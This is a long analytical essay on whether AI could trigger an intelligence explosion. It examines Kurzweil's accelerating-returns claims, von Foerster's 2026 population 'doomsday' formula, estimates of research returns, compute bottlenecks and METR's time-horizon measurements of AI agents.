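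Other analysts find still slower growth. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a blog post, defends Kurzweil's curve against estimates that computing power per dollar doubles only every two or three years. At that pace, it would have grown 64- to 512-fold in 18 years.

The measured trend depends heavily on which machines an analyst picks and what counts as a calculation. Kurzweil charts the best value achieved by each date. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and uses their theoretical speed at a standard level of precision. AI training typically uses less precise arithmetic, which is faster. Comparisons over a century are even rougher. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the scale on a 2001 chart by the economist William Nordhaus differs from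 other sources by about seven orders of magnitude, apparently because of a labelling mistake.

The date of Kurzweil's first milestone has passed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in 2022, has a peak speed of about 83 trillion calculations a second at standard precision, or 52 trillion per $1,000. Kurzweil's figure for a brain is nearly 400 times higher. The card is faster with less precise arithmetic, but still falls short of that figure.

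His forecast for AI has aged better. Leading AI systems now do expert work in programming and mathematics, though many critics in 2005 thought his timeline was far too optimistic. The AI was not late even though the hardware was, which suggests that the price of a brain's worth of computing was a poor guide to when capable AI would arrive. *Halfway to the Singularity* judges Kurzweil better at foreseeing the direction of technology than how people will adopt it.

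### Can one S-curve always replace another?

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess objects that every exponential process in the real world eventually exhausts or disrupts itself. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, for example, keeps doubling until the explosion blows the fuel apart.

Kurzweil agrees that progress from any single method eventually ends, and in 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he thinks technology as a whole can keep growing, unlike rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. Each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new ideas. He accepts that matter and energy set a limit, but doesn't expect computing to approach it this century.

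Computing had already switched methods four times, so another switch was a reasonable guess. But all four examples come from one technology, which stands out because it kept improving. Airliners also switched methods, from propellers to jets, but their cruising speed has barely changed since the 1960s. Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, but AI developers have relied mainly on silicon chips with thousands of simple processors working in parallel.

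Bess also argues that the law leads to absurd speeds. Kurzweil said that the twentieth century's progress would take 20 years at the pace of 2000, and that the same amount would then take 14 years, then 7. Bess keeps halving the time, and by the fifteenth round, about 27 years later, a century's progress takes eight hours.

The calculation is right, but it doesn't follow from Kurzweil's usual claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, successive equal blocks of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth still takes nearly a year. The first two are close to Kurzweil's 14 and 7, so those two figures aren't enough to tell whether growth is exponential or singular.

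### Milestones from the first cells to the computer

Kurzweil extends the law far beyond computing. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, while the main animal body plans appeared within tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years to develop, and early inventions such as the wheel took tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a major change took a century or two, and the World Wide Web spread within a few years.

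Ray Kurzweil claims that the pace of progress now doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That total is correct if each decade is counted at the pace reached by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is just under 15,000 years.

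In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that runs towards the present. Critics objected that he could have chosen the milestones to fit, so he combined fifteen lists, most of them by other people, and found the same trend.

Using more lists doesn't help if their compilers all recorded recent events in finer detail. Suppose a historian picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and others from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. On Kurzweil's scales these points form a straight line, whatever the events were. A historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking toward zero around 1500.

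Some of the acceleration is certainly real, since stone tools barely changed for tens of thousands of years and tools today change much faster. But Kurzweil's plot can't separate real acceleration from the loss of older records, so it can't be used to date a singularity.

### From faster chips to faster history

Even a perfect forecast of computer prices would not show what cheap computing does to everything else. In *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), the investor Steve Jurvetson extends Kurzweil's chart to 128 years and claims that Moore's law is "why we have economic growth". The economy was growing long before computers existed, so Moore's law can't be the whole explanation. The economist John Quiggin, a sceptic, also regards Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's case. In October 2026 he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, and in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) he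 jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away.

Kurzweil's answer is that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected scientists to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design, and he expected many technologies to speed one another up. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. Critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the early machines, but it finished within the planned fifteen years. The cost of reading a genome has since fallen by about 99.997%. Life expectancy has not risen nearly as fast, because reading a genome is only one step in finding a treatment.

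Nordhaus turned this problem into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He mainly asked how easily information technology can replace other things people buy and use. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and the fast-improving sector becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and slower sectors such as housing and care hold back overall growth.

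Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was taking over in this way, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Five of his seven tests found no such sign. The other two found trends moving toward a singularity, but so slowly that it would be about a century away or more.

These results are good evidence that decades of cheaper computers did not start runaway change. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do a researcher's whole job, because Nordhaus's data come from a period when computers were mostly tools for human workers. Repeating the tests on newer data would show whether the results have begun to change.

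### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a forecast in the journal Science that put a date on infinity. They collected 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years and fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. Since the power is almost 1, the curve is nearly a hyperbola, and the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time would have fallen from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

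The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But von Foerster and his colleagues argued seriously for the shape of the curve. Most animals compete for food and space, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. People can communicate and cooperate, they argued, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with population. This corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2 in the growth equation for AI.

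For three decades the forecast did well, as a comparison with actual population shows.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 | 29% |

Actual population stayed ahead of the formula's predictions for so long that in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula stopped fitting well in about 1993.

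The mechanism had failed much earlier. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year and fell below 1% by 2020. The formula required about 1.6% in 1963 and 15.5% in 2020. Growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, so the population got ahead of the forecast, which hid the slowdown for about thirty years. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1987 would have thought the forecast was on track.

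The feedback stopped because people had fewer children as they became richer, better educated and more confident that their children would survive. Better technology still produced more food and goods, but no longer faster population growth. Biological limits would have kept the population from following the formula for much longer anyway. Even the fastest-growing countries have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year through births, and the growth rate given by the formula passed that level in 2002.

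Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite either. Luis Rocha, who discussed the forecast with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant it partly as a warning and wanted people to limit population growth before scarce resources did. The 1960 article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social equivalent of a thermostat, that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, mostly through the separate choices of families.

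### A smooth curve or a few jumps

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained why population might have grown this way. He assumed that every person has some chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Before modern times, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive at about the same standard of living. The larger population then produced more ideas, which made it grow faster.

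Kremer tested in two ways whether larger populations invent more and so grow faster. He found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population from one million BC until the twentieth century. He also used a natural experiment that began about 12,000 years ago, when melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the rest of the world. On his hypothesis, the region with the most people should have advanced furthest. By 1500, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order fits the hypothesis, although the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

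Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides economic history into hunting, farming and industry. Growth was exponential within each era and about a hundred times faster in each new era than in the one before. The world economy now doubles roughly every 20 years, so another jump of that size would make it double about every ten weeks. Hanson was right to call this only a weak suggestion, because it extends a pattern of just two jumps.

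If Kremer is right, growth rises whenever the feedback works, and people could see a singularity approaching. On Hanson's view, growth might look normal until a new mode begins.

The data may be too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a single change. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that figures for ancient population are largely guesswork, since nobody counted the world's people in 5000 BC and historians often fill such gaps by assuming smooth growth. Without those figures, the case for steady acceleration depends heavily on the centuries around the industrial revolution, when growth could have sped up just once.

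A later study supports this. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population curve with data up to 2023 and found that a single hyperbola fits only the period from about 1700 to 2000. Earlier growth followed a much slower curve, and the yearly increase roughly quadrupled at the switch to the faster one. This looks more like a change in the pattern of growth than one law for all of history. However, Yakovenko relies on the same kind of ancient estimates that Garfinkel distrusts.

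Yakovenko also replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. But the population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and Our World in Data puts the yearly increase at 69 million. At that pace, it passed his peak around the end of 2025, even though his curve follows three centuries of earlier data.

Estimates of when a curve will reach infinity are even less reliable. Yakovenko describes an earlier study by Johansen and Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The power in the formula was 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, so a small difference in the curve's shape can move the date by 20 years.

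David Roodman addressed part of this uncertainty in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the median simulation, output became infinite in 2047. The closeness to Kurzweil's date of 2045 means little, since Kurzweil extrapolated from the price of computing. Growth in recent decades was slower than Roodman's model implied. He took the result as a sign that economic growth may be unstable, not as a forecast, and showed that adding limited natural resources to the model could turn an explosion into a collapse.

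### Could AI labour restore the feedback?

Kremer's loop broke when higher output stopped leading to more people. The economic loop that Davidson and colleagues model could replace that link, because extra output would pay for more AI systems that do research, even if people did not have more children.

The new loop could also run much faster than the old one, since a child takes about two decades to become a researcher, while a copy of an AI system needs only a computer. The limit would then be how quickly companies can build chips, power stations and data centres.

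But if research still needed some human judgement, people would remain the bottleneck, and their number now grows by less than 1% a year. People could also decide to spend the extra output on something other than computers, or to limit AI research by law. Von Foerster's curve failed because his formula left out people's choices, and a curve for AI could fail for the same reason.

World population never grew by much more than 2% a year, so even its fastest period of growth is weak evidence about whether new ideas would keep coming with an AI workforce that might double within months. The twentieth century is a closer comparison, because the number of researchers in some fields grew far faster than the population.

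## What past research records say about diminishing returns

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the industry needed more and more researchers to keep up that pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly the required research effort grew for chips and in several other fields. Economists and AI researchers have since tried to do the same for AI by estimating r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1 after full automation, progress accelerates, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

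### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of a skilled worker, so it reflects spending on equipment as well as salaries. If a field keeps growing at the same percentage rate but with twice as many researchers, its research productivity has halved.

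Bloom and his co-authors found that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the yearly fall in chip research productivity, or progress per researcher, at 6.8%, which halves it about every ten years. Research on crop yields and new drugs followed a similar pattern. Across the American economy, the effective number of researchers has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has nearly halved, so research productivity has fallen about 41-fold.

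These results show that ideas get harder to find, but not that r is below 1. At 6.8% a year, research effort takes about 42 years to rise 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the same period, five times as often as research effort, so r is about 5. For the whole economy, r is about a third.

The same paper contains one of the highest and one of the lowest values of r in the literature. Some of the gap comes from what each figure counts. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double its value to its owner, so an r based on economic value would be lower. Chan and colleagues also point out that Bloom's measure of effort includes equipment. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would increase labour while compute stayed roughly fixed, so the relevant r is lower than one based on all spending.

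### Estimates for software and AI

AI research has used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of discoveries that can't be made again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) surveyed methods for estimating how research effort turns into ideas, and applied them to cases that included software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the resulting estimates imply that progress would slow if research effort stopped growing. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson agree, but conclude that AI systems could add research effort fast enough to overcome the slowdown.

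Chan and colleagues take their figures from a 2025 study of three subfields of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The study's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all of which point to acceleration. But two of the 90% intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are also compatible with a fizzle. The third interval is 1.07 to 3.21.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, is lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the returns to efficiency and to capability separately. Its estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), which means that the supply of AI labour doubles 1.07 times when cumulative research effort doubles once.

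The paper estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. These returns concern the tasks that only people can do, which limit total research however many AI systems are running. In the model, halving the share of such tasks raises that limit about sixfold, because the same people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. The paper uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, to estimate how fast the share is shrinking.

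Both returns have to be above 1 for an explosion. When the paper drew random values to reflect the uncertainty in each input, that happened in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The model doesn't include the compute that experiments need, so 49% is best read as the chance that AI labour alone would be enough for an explosion.

### How researchers infer r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so all these estimates come from research by people. If growth is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both rates from recent history. They assume that research effort triples each year, because staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which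 makes r equal to 1.

Other estimates of efficiency give very different answers. If research effort triples each year, they imply the following values of r.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | initial training in general | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | the whole development process | 1.1 |
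| 10-fold | the whole development process | 2.1 |

The last two rows are supposed to measure the same thing. *Efficiency vs Capability* finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs would resolve 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of its simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

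Research effort is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a subfield. A narrow definition of the subfield leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error distorts r if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed. Suppose efficiency rose eightfold, which is three doublings, while the number of authors rose fourfold, which is two. Dividing three by two gives an r of 1.5. If the number of people who contributed actually rose sixteenfold, which is four doublings, r is 0.75.

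A more serious problem is that compute was growing while researchers improved the algorithms. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and some of the gains credited to better ideas may have needed that extra compute. Chan and colleagues expect this to make estimates of r too high for a world in which compute is fixed.

Some of the progress credited to algorithms may also have come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Filtering web text seems to be a one-time gain. Building new training exercises could bring gains for longer, and AI systems could help build them.

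Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later training and better tools, which have also improved AI a great deal. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Nobody knows in which direction this mismatch skews the estimates.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

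Chan and colleagues work out what the figures from Ho and Whitfill would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ (the gain from more simultaneous research) is 1.40 and β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) is 1.01. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. The growth rate of software quality rises with the power λ − β, which is 0.39. Each doubling of quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
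2. Each doubling takes 1/1.31 of the time of the one before, or about 76%.
3. For growth to become ten times faster, quality has to double about 8.5 times.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, take about 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But most of the acceleration comes at the end. At today's pace, 8.5 doublings would take 38 months, so progress over the whole period averages only a little more than twice today's pace.

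If the doublings keep shrinking forever, their lengths add up to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Progress in the model therefore becomes infinitely fast less than two months after it becomes ten times faster. That is impossible, so the model must fail before month 19, and it might well fail before month 17. A doubling would take about two weeks by then, but training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Developers would have to find most of their gains without new training runs, such as by improving the same AI model repeatedly. Chan and colleagues make the forecast conditional on r staying constant and no other bottleneck appearing.

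The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if they never duplicated one another's work and even sped it up. *Efficiency vs Capability* limits λ to at most 1. The table keeps r at about 1.39, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and varies λ.

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten times faster after | Infinitely fast after |
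|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months | 49 months |

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months and the 17 months become 29. But the calculation starts from today's pace, and full automation would add a huge number of AI researchers more or less at once, which would bring all these dates forward.

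### Whether thinking can replace experiments

How badly a shortage of compute for experiments would hold AI researchers back depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to use prices to determine whether compute and researchers can replace each other in AI research. If AI companies use far more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, one can probably replace the other. If they keep the ratio nearly fixed, research needs both. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

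The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible. Better algorithms alone wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. It uses 10 for its largest training run and the other 90 for experiments, each a tenth the size of that run, so it can run 90 of them. Then its algorithms become twice as efficient. The company could now train its old model with 5 units, but it uses 10 again to train a better one. An experiment a tenth of that size still takes 1 unit, so the company can still run only 90.

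If small experiments are enough, the same discovery lets the company run more of them. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and nobody has published data on how often this happens.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. This shows that experiments were worth paying for when researchers were scarce and expensive, but not how much a company would need them if expert labour were nearly free.

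*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), gives another reason for doubt. It reports yearly gains of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones, which compound over seven years to about 17-fold and 600-fold. Much of the difference comes from advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves a great deal of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

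If the pattern continues, a company that can't get more compute will benefit less from new algorithms than the past record suggests, but it will also have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute.

### Naam's case against a runaway

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI helping to improve itself would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He bases this on the model by Cunningham and colleagues. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

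According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam also argues that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and that progress shows no sign of accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also discusses, do find that AI progress has accelerated, but they also find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

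Each advance does take more effort than the last, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Each doubling of chip density also took more effort than the last, yet r for chips was about 5. The increase also depends on the scale used to measure progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, gaining ten points takes more than four times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). On a scale like that, each point would take more compute than the last even if ideas weren't getting harder to find, so the increase is informative only when compared with how much each point speeds up research.

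Naam's claim that progress isn't accelerating now looks wrong. Chan and colleagues note that the time horizon used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024, and METR reported in November 2026 that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. But staff and compute were also growing throughout. Even if AI is speeding up progress, progress can slow down again if staff and compute stop growing.

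Smith quotes a different reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving famous open problems within a few years. In both fields, researchers can check results, and persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring areas help. This is a good reason to think that AI will soon match the best AI researchers, but it doesn't settle how quickly the remaining ideas get harder, which is Naam's main point. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model that compares AI research to picking apples, with each AI system able to reach only a certain height. AI systems could clear the lower branches very quickly and then slow down until someone built one that could reach higher.

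### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small gain in AI capability has to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To find the strength of the loop, they multiply three numbers:

- **The returns to research effort.** They use 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Past models suggest that one more point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
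- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which one more point raises research effort, and almost no data exist for it.

If returns are 1, 15% more research effort eventually yields 15% more efficiency, which is worth one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

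To see how close AI has come, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made research more than nine times as productive.

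The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic staff, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate. It also describes the work people do, and research output would rise by less because it depends on compute too.

A second way to estimate the effect of capability on research gives a much lower figure. Older data suggest that one more point of capability is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running those copies, one more point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. That is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold, the same shortfall that Naam reports. By this estimate, the loop can't sustain itself until at least half of all research spending goes on running AI researchers.

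But no company has published that share, and it is probably rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The data on the value of a point date from 2023, before AI agents did much research. So the 1.5% to 3% range may describe the recent past better than the present.

The 9% is also an average, while the threshold applies to the latest gain. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the remaining 4. The average gain per point would still be 9%, but each of the last 4 points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out that it could pass the threshold soon.

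Changing the assumed returns to research effort, r, can also reverse the conclusion. If r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and the 9% would already exceed it. If r is 0.73, the threshold rises to 21%. These figures most likely mean that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, but they are of little help in predicting how long that will last.

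### Experiments that would narrow the range

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing data that AI companies either have or could collect. Since the speed of efficiency progress matters most, the easiest improvement would be for companies to publish the training compute for each model since 2024. They could also train old and new designs at several sizes and report how much compute the new designs save at each size. This would show how much of the progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

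Cunningham and colleagues propose testing whether labour can replace compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Experiments aren't much of a bottleneck if a team with twice the labour and the same compute gets nearly as far as a team with twice as much of both, but they are a severe one if it gets no further than an ordinary team. This would be expensive with human researchers, but companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

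Measuring the effect of capability on research requires a separate trial, in which some researchers get a newer model and others keep the previous one. The trial has to compare whole projects, including the time spent waiting for experiments, because a model can save hours of coding without producing the result any sooner. If r is 1 and the newer model scored two points higher, the threshold would be a gain of about 32% in research output. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point was rising towards the threshold.

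## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

The first claim in the chain, that AI can take over the work of improving AI, is easier to test than claims about the returns to research effort. Experimenters can give AI systems tasks from AI development, score the results and compare them with the work of skilled people.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it because an ordinary benchmark score gives little idea of how much useful work a system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

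1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that acts over many steps, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

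A curve of this kind has the formula

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about five minutes. An agent can have a time horizon of a full working day and still fail at many short jobs.

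| Measured in | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models, on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

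The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The rise from 1 hour to 27 since March 2025 is almost five doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The pace therefore seems to have increased, although METR changed its tasks during that period. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about an earlier update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as developers used up the quick gains from training models on tasks with checkable answers. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

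### How much the time horizon can tell us

The individual figures are much less precise than they look in the table. Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to measure its limits. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for its figure as 5.3 to 66 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the larger collection, METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

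In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for errors in the human timings might lower the time horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. At the present pace of improvement, models would make up a 30% cut in less than two months.

The data don't clearly show whether time horizons are growing exponentially or faster. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves to the same measurements. On the exponential curve, time horizons reach one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. On a curve with a rising growth rate, they reach one month in November 2027 and 125 years in December 2029. If a month means 167 working hours, METR's latest figures would put the one-month horizon around September 2027, earlier than both curves. This favors the faster curve, but only weakly, because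 the new figures come from different tasks.

A time horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours. People often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for that long, a misreading that METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, corrected in January 2026. Agents are usually several times faster than the person when they succeed. The comparison is also with someone more like a new hire than an experienced employee, because the tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or project.

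Work inside a company is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% reliability with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of AI on their own internal work. The time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to treat METR's time horizons as hours of ordinary work. But if performance on internal work improved as fast as on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. Naam argues that performance on internal work is improving much more slowly, which would be a more serious objection.

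### Agents against human experts

The comparison with human researchers has changed a great deal since 2024, when METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems. People and agents started each problem from the same working solution and tried to improve it on the same kind of computer. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts, but the agents found the quick improvements and then got stuck. The experts were slightly ahead after eight hours, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

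By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. These tasks have checkable answers, and the people had limited time, so the result doesn't mean the models match the best specialists who have spent months on one problem.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a harder comparison. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as they can on eight chips. The task resembles the first stage of training a leading model, at a tiny fraction of the size. Developers of much larger models have adopted at least one method invented for the contest.

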